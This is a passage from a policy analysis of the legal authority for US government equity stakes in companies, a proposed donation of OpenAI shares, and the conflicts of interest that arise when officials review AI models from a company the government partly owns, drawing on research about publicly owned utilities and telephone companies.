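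| Stakes | Power the government appears to rely on | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DFC investments | A 2018 law that lets it buy minority stakes | Little, if the project fits the agency's mission abroad |
| Intel, xLight, and the quantum and chip-research companies | Commerce's power to set the terms of CHIPS Act awards | The act does not expressly let Commerce take shares |
| MP Materials and other defense suppliers | The Defense Production Act or the Industrial Base Fund | Neither law clearly covers shares |
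| The Energy Department's stakes | Its power to set the terms of loans | Whether those terms can include shares |
| U.S. Steel golden share | The power to put conditions on foreign takeovers | Whether keeping plants open is a matter of national security |
| Proposed FAA warrant | Probably the agency's broad power to make contracts | Officials have not stated a basis |

The 2018 law, as Congress passed it, let the DFC supply at most 30% of the equity in a project and required it to sell its shares as soon as that was commercially feasible. The DFC's main job is to support development in poorer countries, so it is an unlikely owner of 5% of OpenAI.

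Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon until 2025, writes in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026) that the Small Business Administration also has authority from Congress to hold equity. Critics of the newer stakes can cite such laws as evidence that Congress grants this power explicitly when it wants an agency to have it.

### The disputed reading of the CHIPS Act

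The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department make grants, contracts and "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. An "other transaction" is a flexible agreement outside the usual rules for grants and purchases. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, Commerce apparently used this power at Intel. *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (Tierney, 2025) reports that the department claims its discretion over grants lets it ask for shares in return. The Biden administration had already used that discretion to demand part of the cash flow from very successful projects.

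Opponents reply that Congress created a subsidy program and never gave Commerce the power to invest. Tierney, a law professor, notes that Congress did not adopt an amendment proposed by Senators Sanders and Warren that would have required equity stakes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Congress may have been willing to permit stakes without requiring them.

The timing is a bigger problem for the government, because Intel already had a signed grant contract when Commerce asked for the shares. *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, points out that Congress had canceled other Biden-era spending but not the CHIPS Act money, and argues that a grant belongs to its recipient once the government has made it. That argument is stronger for the $850 million Intel had earned by June 2025 than for the money that still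 depended on construction milestones.

Commerce has a stronger legal case for taking shares in the quantum and chip-research companies, because it warned them about shares before they applied. Congress also told a national semiconductor center to set up an investment fund for start-ups, so it expected some CHIPS Act research money to go into equity. However, Commerce canceled that center's funding.

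Peter Harrell, a lawyer whom Tierney quotes, thinks the government has "colorable" authority to take stakes in private companies, meaning that the legal argument for it is plausible enough to make in court. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find its deal with the government "unauthorized, void or voidable".

### The lawsuit over Intel's shares

Richard Paisner, the Intel shareholder whose complaint is the source of many details about the deal, sued on March 5, 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court that specializes in company law. He sued Intel's directors, the Commerce Department and Secretary Lutnick. Most of his claims are derivative, which means he brings them on Intel's behalf and Intel would receive any damages. Paisner argues that:

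- the contract is void because no law allows the government to acquire Intel's shares
- the directors breached their duties by approving it under pressure, without properly examining whether it was legal or what else they could do
- they wasted Intel's assets by giving away shares for money the company had already earned or had a right to receive
- they gained power for themselves, at other shareholders' expense, by having the government vote with the board

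He also objects that the law firm Skadden advised the board. Skadden had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and he alleges that this included work for the Commerce Department.

Paisner wants the court to declare the contract void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, return the shares in escrow to Intel, and make the directors pay damages. He does not propose that Intel return the $8.9 billion.

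The Commerce Department moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The court record, Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists Richard Andrews as the judge and shows two May 21 motions to dismiss, one from Intel and its directors and the other from Lutnick and the department. Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated better terms. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). "Expressly" is a strong word here, because the power depends on a general clause about the terms of awards.

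The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, Stan reports. No judge had ruled on whether the stake is legal by early December, and the case could end without such a ruling, as a similar one did after the 2008 financial crisis. The government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG during that crisis in exchange for a rescue loan. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal right to demand the shares, but he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017 without deciding whether the Fed had acted lawfully. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue, not to the shareholder who brought the case.

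Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, which avoids part of that problem. But he never asked Intel's board to bring the case, so he has to convince the judge that asking would have been futile.

### The Pentagon's authority

The Defense Department has never publicly explained which law allows it to buy shares. Early in Trump's second term, the White House budget office asked Congress to include that authority in the annual defense bill, which suggests that the office doubted the Pentagon already had it. Congress did not include it. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) examines the two laws that officials have reportedly cited and concludes that the stakes are "probably not" lawful.

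The first is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make purchases and support production for national defense. The Pentagon could argue that buying shares helps develop "production capabilities", which the act allows. But the president must personally certify that there is a shortfall threatening national defense and that the purchase is the best practical remedy, and he must notify Congress. Congress must also approve in advance any spending above $50 million, and the MP Materials stock alone cost $400 million. The president can waive these requirements, but Press found no notice to Congress and no public waiver.

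Press also notes that the act once had a separate section that let the government requisition property. He thinks much of that section would have been superfluous if the purchasing section already let the government acquire interests in companies. This argument is less convincing than his point about the missing steps, because seizing property is very different from buying shares from a willing company.

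The second law governs the Industrial Base Fund, which supports defense suppliers. In July 2025 Congress gave the fund more than $8 billion, including $5 billion for "investments in critical minerals supply chains". In ordinary usage, "investment" can include buying shares. But in December 2025 Congress listed the ways the fund could pay out its money and did not include share purchases. The Pentagon bought its MP stock before that change but announced a $1 billion stake in L3Harris's missile business afterward.

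Companies that receive federal money rarely want to challenge the deal in court, and most other people cannot show that it harmed them personally. Press thinks that if the Pentagon awards a contract to a company it partly owns, a losing bidder could now challenge the award on the grounds that the government had a financial interest in the winner.

### Congress's attempt to set rules

Senators proposed limits on the Pentagon's investments in June 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill*. The Senate then included an equity provision in its defense bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Press explains that it would:

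- give the power to buy shares to the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's investment office
- ban the use of Industrial Base Fund authorities for such purchases
- limit how much the Pentagon could invest and in which fields

The provision had passed the Senate by September but was not yet law. The House and Senate usually agree on a final defense bill in December, and they can drop or rewrite anything that only one of them has passed. Even if it became law unchanged, it would cover the Pentagon's investments but not the Commerce Department's stake in Intel or any donation from OpenAI to a fund for citizens.

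Congress had another chance to act because the Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Taylor-Kale reported in July that lawmakers were considering an update to the act that would formally let the president take equity stakes. She supports such stakes for national defense but wants Congress to define when the government can take them and to add rules against conflicts of interest and political favoritism.

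### What changes if the shares are a gift

A donation from OpenAI would avoid one of the main problems with the existing stakes, because the government would not have to show that Congress had appropriated money to buy the shares. Officials would still need legal authority to accept the shares, keep them and spend any income from them.

The Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Burnison* (1950) that the federal government as a whole can accept gifts without a special law. An individual agency generally cannot keep a gift for its own use unless Congress has allowed it, because agencies could otherwise raise money outside Congress's control. Congress has given this permission to many departments, including Treasury and Commerce, whose secretaries can each accept, hold and use gifts of property to help their department's work. Shares count as property, so either secretary could probably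 accept them.

Using the shares for a citizens' dividend would be much harder. A payment to every American has little to do with the Commerce Department's ordinary work, and only slightly more to do with the Treasury's. If either department sold the shares, the money would go into a separate gift fund, which the department can invest only in federal government securities, so it could not exchange OpenAI's shares for a broad mix of other companies' shares.

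Another law lets the Treasury accept shares on the condition that it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt. This is the clearest existing route for a gift of shares, but at OpenAI's March valuation, the whole 5% would pay off only about 0.1% of the debt.

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury promptly and without deductions. Shares are not money, so the act does not stop an agency from holding them. It does apply to dividends and to cash from selling the shares, which go to the Treasury's general account unless another law, such as a department's gift law, directs them elsewhere. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, so Trump could not order the Treasury to send each American part of the proceeds without an appropriation from Congress.

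Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency can create or acquire a corporation to act as a federal agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. A 5% holding would not turn OpenAI into such a corporation, but officials would need such a law to set up a new federal corporation to manage the shares. They probably could not avoid this requirement by asking someone else to create the corporation. In 1998 the Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Communications Commission had broken this law by directing a private association to create two corporations, which ran subsidies for internet connections at schools and rural clinics.

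### Whether the donation needs an act of Congress

The fund Altman reportedly described would need an act of Congress, but some simpler versions of OpenAI's donation could go ahead without one.

| Step | New law needed? |
|---|---|
| The Treasury or Commerce accepts the shares | Probably not |
| The department holds them for many years | Uncertain; it would have to show that they help its work |
| The Treasury sells them to reduce the debt | No |
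| A new federal corporation manages them | Yes |
| The government exchanges them for a broad mix of shares | Yes |
| The government pays citizens a regular dividend | Yes |
| OpenAI puts shares in a private trust for the public | No |

In his February 2025 executive order on a sovereign wealth fund, Trump asked officials to consider whether they would need legislation. The order could not supply the missing authority, because a president cannot appropriate money.

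The Trump accounts offer a partial way around Congress. The 2025 tax law that created them lets charities give money to large groups of children, such as all those born in a particular year, and the Treasury distributes it. The accounts can hold only low-cost funds that track an index of mostly American companies, so OpenAI could not put its own shares in them, but its nonprofit foundation could sell some of its OpenAI shares and donate the cash. Children would benefit from OpenAI's past growth, but the government would own no part of the company.

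If officials accepted the shares without legal authority to keep them, it might be hard to find anyone able to challenge them in court. OpenAI would be unlikely to sue over its own donation, and federal courts rarely let people sue solely as taxpayers. A competitor might have a case if it lost a federal contract to OpenAI. Congress could also investigate or pass a law.

### How the budget would record the shares

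Federal budget rules make buying shares look more expensive than lending the same amount. Suppose the government lends a company $100 million and expects to recover $90 million in today's money. The budget records a cost of $10 million. If the government buys $100 million of shares instead, the budget records the full $100 million as spending, even if the government could sell them for that amount the next day.

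The budget counts gains on shares only when the government receives cash. If the government could sell its whole Intel stake at the December 4 price, the budget would record $25.9 billion of receipts that year. Officials who want a smaller deficit therefore have a reason to sell, even if the timing is poor.

Donated shares would look even better in the budget. The government would presumably record no spending when it received them, and all proceeds from selling them later would count as receipts. A citizens' dividend would offset those receipts. If the fund sold $2.1 billion of shares in a year and paid all the proceeds to the public, the deficit would not change.

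Congress can write different rules for a particular fund, as it did in 2001 when it let a new railroad pension trust invest in private companies. Congress also told budget officials to treat the trust's purchases as exchanges of assets rather than spending. A law creating an AI fund could do the same.

### Whether a company can give freely to its regulator

A gift must be voluntary, which is hard to establish when the recipient has power over the donor's business. The government had already persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and it also buys AI services and controls exports.

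The available evidence suggests OpenAI had more choice than Intel. Altman raised the idea himself, and no one has reported a warning like the one Intel's board received. TechSpot writes that after the Intel deal, Lutnick released a video of Intel's chief executive welcoming the government as a shareholder, and that some employees reportedly joked it looked like a hostage video. Even without a threat, though, an executive could worry about disappointing officials who will judge the company's next model.

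If officials demanded shares in return for approving a model, the company could argue that the government had taken its property illegally. In the AIG case, the trial judge ruled against the government even though AIG's board had agreed to the terms. The Supreme Court has also held that what officials demand from landowners in return for building permits must be connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it. No court has applied that rule to the release of an AI model, and a company that depended on the government's goodwill might never sue.

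OpenAI's investors might be more willing to sue. Delaware law allows companies to make charitable gifts, but courts can examine whether the size of a gift is reasonable. OpenAI is losing money, so a $42.6 billion donation would be open to the same accusation of waste that Paisner makes against Intel's board. OpenAI's directors could answer that the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must weigh its public mission alongside shareholders' interests. Their position would be safer if shareholders approved the donation first, or if willing shareholders donated their own shares.

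## How owning shares could influence the regulation of AI companies

Federal officials can ask a developer to hold back an AI model, bar foreigners from using it, choose which companies supply the government, and challenge mergers. Any of these decisions can raise or lower a company's value by billions of dollars. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, it would share in those gains or losses. The most important power here is pre-release review, in which federal officials examine a powerful AI model before its developer releases it widely.

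### The June 2026 executive order

The current rules on review come from section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

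- ask whether a model it is still developing is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the 30 days come before a model's public release. Under the order's text, they come before the model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

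The order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the order also cites no law that would allow one, and argues that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one. Formally, then, OpenAI could release a new model without showing it to anyone in government.

The order does not address federal ownership of AI companies, but the Treasury helped design the system and the Commerce Department had an advisory role. Both departments could plausibly receive OpenAI's shares, because Congress has allowed them to accept gifts of property. The same Cabinet secretary could therefore hold the shares and help decide how the government reviews the company's models.

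### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government was testing models before the order. By early May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

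On June 12 the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone, only days after launching them.

On June 24, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick reportedly warned him not to release it without prior approval, Tom's Hardware writes. On June 26, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of customers, whom the government had to clear first. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 was below the level of cyber risk that OpenAI classes as critical. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company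 said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The Financial Times had reported a week earlier that Altman had proposed the 5% stake to the same two men.

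OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The text of the order neither requires nor grants permission, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's models off the market. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the limited launch, had reached much the same conclusion.

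### Review in December 2026

The White House showed a finished or nearly finished framework to the leading developers on August 4 but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration has also withheld key documents from a nonprofit that sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

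Outsiders therefore have to piece the process together from press reports, chiefly Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from August and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

| Question | Reported answer |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though neither term has a clear definition |
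| When? | For up to 30 days, when the model is nearly ready to launch |
| Who reviews them? | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| What happens to the model? | It stays in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's own staff |
| What about open models? | The framework leaves them out |

Officials also appear to influence who gets a model first. CNBC's sources said in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early customers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House again said participation was voluntary. By September it also wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. CAISI has since become the Center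 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

A conflict of interest would be harder to detect because the tests are classified and the standard for passing them is unknown. Suppose officials took five days to clear a model from a company the government partly owned, but held a competitor's model for 30. Nobody outside the government could check whether the competitor's model was really more dangerous.

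### Contracts, export licenses, mergers and permits

Officials have other ways to help or harm an AI company:

| Power | What officials decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Which companies supply AI to federal agencies | The Pentagon has fought in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI has a contract for classified systems |
| Export controls | Who abroad can buy chips or use models | Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licenses |
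| Antitrust | Whether to challenge a merger or a monopoly | In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission began a study of large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Permits | Whether a data center can use federal land or meets federal environmental rules | In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers |

The chip arrangement gives the government a more direct financial interest in a licensing decision than a small stake would. If the Commerce Department licenses $1 billion of sales to China, the government receives $150 million. If it instead owned 5% of the seller, and the sales earned $500 million after tax, its share of that profit would be $25 million.

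In antitrust, an owner's interests can directly oppose the public's. Shareholders gain at customers' expense if a company buys its strongest competitor and raises prices. Federal permits are less important for most data centers because state and local governments usually control land use.

The new Congress may examine how officials have used some of these powers. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to investigate chip licenses, military AI contracts and CAISI's independence (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

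### What a delay would cost the government

The money the government could lose on a 5% stake looks trivial next to its other income. If a delay cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 2%, or about $17 billion, the holder of 5% would lose about $0.85 billion. The federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, which is more than $0.85 billion every hour and a half. Even if a ban on a model halved the company's value, the government would lose $21.3 billion, or 0.4% of a year's revenue.

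The corporate income tax supports the same argument. The government already takes $21 of every $100 of taxable profit. Shareholders own the remaining $79, so a 5% stake would add $3.95 to the government's part, bringing it to about $25. If the first $21 has not stopped officials from regulating companies strictly, another $4 seems unlikely to.

This is a good answer to the worry that the Treasury would endanger the public because it needed the money. But the comparison with tax is weaker than it looks, partly because OpenAI is losing money. A company can use past losses to offset up to 80% of its taxable income in a later year, so a stake in a young AI company could be worth more to the government than the tax. If OpenAI offset the full 80%, it would pay $4.20 in tax on $100 of profit, and the government's 5% share of the remaining profit would be $4.79.

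Tax also gives officials little reason to prefer one American company to another. Suppose a delay moves $1 billion of taxable profit from OpenAI to a competitor, and both pay the full 21% rate. The government collects $210 million in tax either way. But if it owns 5% of OpenAI and none of the competitor, its share of after-tax profit falls by about $40 million. That is much less than the tax, but it is the government's only financial reason to favor OpenAI.

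Losses on shares are also easier for the public to see than lost tax revenue. Nobody can look up how much tax revenue the government loses when a model is delayed, and the effect may take years to appear, but a listed company's share price reacts within minutes. After Intel's poor forecast in October 2026, anyone could work out that the government's stake had lost about $12 billion in a day. An official who held back a model from a listed AI company might face headlines about the government's loss that evening, but no figures would ever show the harm that the delay prevented.

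Voters may care more about the shares' value if the shares pay for something they expect to receive. With a 5% stake in OpenAI, this political pressure would be slight. The 2% loss in the example would reduce a yearly payout from the shares by about 12 cents a person. The pressure would be much greater under Senator Sanders's plan for a $7 trillion fund that pays every American $1,000 a year. A 30% fall in AI shares could cut that dividend by $300, and voters would complain to Congress. Altman's smaller stake would benefit the public less, but it would also give voters less reason to oppose strict regulation.

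### Favoring companies that contribute

Altman wants every leading developer to give the government the same percentage of its shares. Even then, the government would have a reason to favor those developers over companies outside the arrangement, including start-ups that had not yet given it any shares.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the unpublished review rules already give large companies an advantage. Those companies have read the framework, and most of their smaller competitors have not. Smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval. If the government also owned part of the companies whose models it reviewed, smaller developers would have even more reason to doubt its neutrality.

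A government that owned shares in closed developers would probably be most tempted to favor them when regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic lose business when customers switch to these models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the two companies' leading models on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. The August framework does not cover open models, so their developers currently avoid the 30-day wait. Officials could later restrict open models, and they would have serious security reasons, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The government's shares would also give it a financial reason, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason had influenced the decision.

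A company that refused to contribute might also fear retaliation, and its refusal would be easy to identify if all its main competitors had agreed. But ownership should not be blamed for too much, because politics can distort these decisions even when no public money is at stake. The government owned no shares in OpenAI when the Pentagon began its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, or when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in June. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says the administration's record of punishing its opponents leaves little reason to trust it.

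### Reluctance to let a company fail

If OpenAI ran out of money, a government that owned 5% of the company could lose its entire holding. Officials could try to prevent this with a loan, a large contract or a lenient decision about the company's next model. Leniency would be especially tempting because it would require no government spending.

A small stake is a poor financial reason for a rescue. Suppose OpenAI needed $10 billion to survive and would then be worth $100 billion. The government would spend $10 billion to save shares worth $5 billion, while the other owners kept $95 billion. A sensible investor would refuse, or demand many more shares in return. An elected official might still agree, because the collapse of a company the president had presented as a public investment would be embarrassing, and the cost of a loan might not become clear until after the next election.

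If the government owned shares in OpenAI, lenders might expect it to rescue the company even if nobody had promised a rescue. If that expectation lowered the interest rate on $50 billion of debt by one percentage point, OpenAI would pay $500 million a year less in interest than a competitor with the same debt but no government backing. It could also borrow more and take greater risks. Some of this would happen without a stake, because the government might rescue a major AI company to protect the economy or the military's supply of AI. The shares would strengthen the expectation, and lenders would know which companies it applied to.

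### Pressure on the company

A shareholder can put pressure on a company by voting against its directors or threatening to sell. With 5% of OpenAI, the government could not outvote the foundation that controls the company. A threat to sell might be more effective, because federal reviewers would have seen OpenAI's models before other investors. If the government sold its shares, buyers might suspect that the reviewers had found a serious problem, and OpenAI would have more trouble raising money.

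The reviewers' knowledge creates a second difficulty. Suppose they knew that a model would be late, and the fund sold shares before anyone announced the delay. The public would avoid a loss, but the buyers would suffer it. Even if nobody in the fund had known about the delay, the buyers would have reason to be suspicious.

Reviewing models before release gives officials much more influence over OpenAI than 5% of its shares could. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration could extract concessions from a developer whose revenue depends on its approval. Some concessions might serve the public at first, but later ones could restrict speech. Trump has already issued an executive order against what he calls "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before approving its release.

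None of this requires shares, but shares would give the two sides something else to trade. Officials could ask for a larger stake before they cleared a model, or a company could offer one in the hope of a quicker decision. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, and Altman had first suggested a stake more than a year before the review. But he was discussing a gift worth tens of billions of dollars with officials who were deciding when his company could sell its newest product. The same situation would arise at each future review, particularly if the first donation had no agreed limit.

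### Officials' own investments

An official has a personal conflict of interest when a decision could change his or her own wealth. In an institutional conflict, the government or one of its agencies stands to gain, even if the official does not.

Federal law generally makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own investments, unless they qualify for an exemption or a waiver. But it does not treat the government's own shares as a conflict of interest for government employees. The law also exempts the president and vice president from the rule on personal investments, so Trump can lawfully make decisions about companies in which he has invested.

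Trump's accounts have bought Intel shares. Financial disclosures released in November 2025 showed that he had also bought Intel bonds after the government took its stake in the company. The administration has said that an outside financial institution manages his portfolio and that neither he nor his family has a role in running it. If so, Trump did not choose the purchases, but he can still find out what he owns from his disclosures, which a blind trust would prevent.

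An official's personal conflict of interest over Intel would involve far less money than the government's institutional one. Suppose an official had $1 million of Intel shares when they traded at $60. If a decision raised the price by $5, the official would gain about $83,000 and the government about $2.2 billion. The official could still be more tempted by the $83,000, because the official could keep it.

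An official with a conflict of interest can leave a decision to a colleague, but the government cannot hand over the review of AI models without giving up some of its authority. The FAA similarly has to judge software made by its own supplier.

Personal and institutional conflicts can also reinforce each other. The Center for American Progress describes a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. If the government also owned shares in that competitor, he could justify the decision as protecting the public's investment. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations toward Trump's White House ballroom.

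### How a stake could improve oversight

Trump argues that Americans would like AI better if public stakes gave them a share in its success. That might reduce opposition to data centers and to AI in general. But public stakes would not obviously improve regulation, because people who profit from AI have a reason to resent rules that slow it down.

A better argument is that an owner has a lot to lose from a disaster. A private investor may plan to sell soon, but a public fund could hold its shares for decades and would lose money if a reckless release destroyed the company's reputation. This gives the government some financial reason to be careful, though often too little. Suppose a delay would reduce OpenAI's value by 2%, while an immediate release carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cut its value in half. The expected loss from the accident is only 0.5%, so a shareholder would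 prefer to release the model.

If the same accident would also do $3 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage to them would be $30 billion, more than the $17 billion the delay would cost the company. The public would be better off waiting, but the share price would not reflect most of the damage unless courts made OpenAI pay for it. Officials have other reasons to care about the victims, and one hopes these would matter more to them than the government's shares.

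Owning shares could also give the government information. Pre-release review concentrates on models nearly ready to launch, but companies may use a powerful model internally for months before that. Nolan notes that many proposals for overseeing AI have overlooked this internal use. A government with a seat on the board, or a contractual right to see the company's plans, could learn about such a model earlier. The stake OpenAI discussed might provide neither. Congress could also require companies to report the same information without the government owning any shares, and this requirement would cover developers that had not donated shares.

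Owning shares could give the government leverage over AI releases, which the executive order gives it no formal power to stop. A company could agree by contract to let the government veto the release of dangerous models, much as U.S. Steel gave the president a veto over plant closures. A contract would be more predictable than threats of export controls, and a court could enforce it. It would also let the president acquire a major regulatory power through a private deal with each company. The government would not need to own 5% of the profits to hold the veto, so it could have this leverage without most of the financial conflict of interest.

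### Whether more federal control is desirable

Some critics worry that officials already slow AI development too much. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, called Kimi K3's performance "concerning". He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

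Sacks's complaint about restrictions on models complicates the argument about shares. If officials are too cautious, a financial reason to allow earlier releases would help correct that, but it would make matters worse if they are already too lenient. Shares would still be an odd way to correct excessive caution, because the strength of the incentive would depend on how many the government owned rather than how dangerous a model was. Officials also already have strong reasons to hurry, because they want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

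Altman wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" for AI. That same week, he proposed a US-led international forum to set standards. Axios suggested that such a forum could let the government invest in AI companies while regulating them less heavily itself.

The current system is far from Altman's principle. Appointed officials apply a framework that most of the public has never seen, under an order that Congress did not vote on. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight into a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress also wants to let companies challenge restrictions in court and let Congress overturn them.

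Members of Congress would also have an institutional conflict of interest if their voters received a dividend from AI shares. But they would have to debate the rules and vote on them in public, and every company could read the same rules, whether it had given the government 5% of its shares or none.

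## What happened when governments regulated companies they profited from

Shares in an AI company would give the government a reason to regulate it gently, but officials may not act on it. Some evidence comes from older cases. American regulators have enforced pollution laws against public utilities, European governments have regulated telephone companies they partly owned, and federal officials regulated the safety of General Motors' cars while the Treasury was its largest shareholder. The most recent case is Nvidia's agreement to give the US government a share of its revenue from chip sales to China.

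### Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how often public and private facilities broke two federal environmental laws, and how often regulators punished them. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

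The two political scientists estimated the effect of public ownership using regressions that allowed for other differences between the facilities, such as size, past violations, local poverty rate and state.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
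| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the plants and hospitals had a serious clean-air violation in a typical year, so a 20% increase is about one percentage point.

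The last three rows matter most for OpenAI because they concern what regulators did, but only one of them is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover nearly every facility, so sampling error does not explain the gaps they measured. That is a fair defense of the numbers as a description of those years, but a weaker one of the claim that public ownership caused the gaps, since chance also affects which violators regulators punish.

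Other results are less clear. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large air polluters instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference in violations was no longer significant. In an earlier study of water utilities, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded that public and private systems complied about equally well. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results contain several differences and broadly agree with their own.

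### Why a utility is a poor model for OpenAI

Regulators usually had no financial interest in the public facilities they inspected, because most of the facilities belonged to local governments, while the regulators worked for the federal Environmental Protection Agency or the states. Konisky and Teodoro attribute the leniency to politics. A city has to persuade voters or politicians to pay for new equipment, while a private company can often pass the cost on to customers. Regulators also cannot realistically close a city's only water supply, and they may see its managers as fellow public servants.

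A public agency can also ask politicians for relief. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, but Congress then exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish.

Few of these reasons would apply to a government that owned 5% of OpenAI. A city's residents pay all of a $1 million fine on their water utility, but if regulators fined OpenAI $1 million, the government would collect the money and its shares would lose about $50,000 in value. OpenAI's managers would still answer mainly to other owners. The study is better evidence that regulators can be reluctant to punish organizations with political allies, and a company might gain such allies if millions of voters received a dividend from it.

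### State shares in telephone companies

European telephone companies are a closer parallel. In the late 1990s, many governments still owned large parts of their former monopolies, such as Deutsche Telekom and France Télécom. New competitors had to pay these companies to connect calls to their customers, so a high connection price helped the former monopoly at its rivals' expense. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) compared regulated connection prices in the 15 countries then in the European Union, using data from 1997 to 2003.

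Researchers found that competitors paid more where the government owned more of the former monopoly. The effect was weaker where the law gave the regulator more independence from the government. OpenAI's smaller competitors might fear this kind of favoritism.

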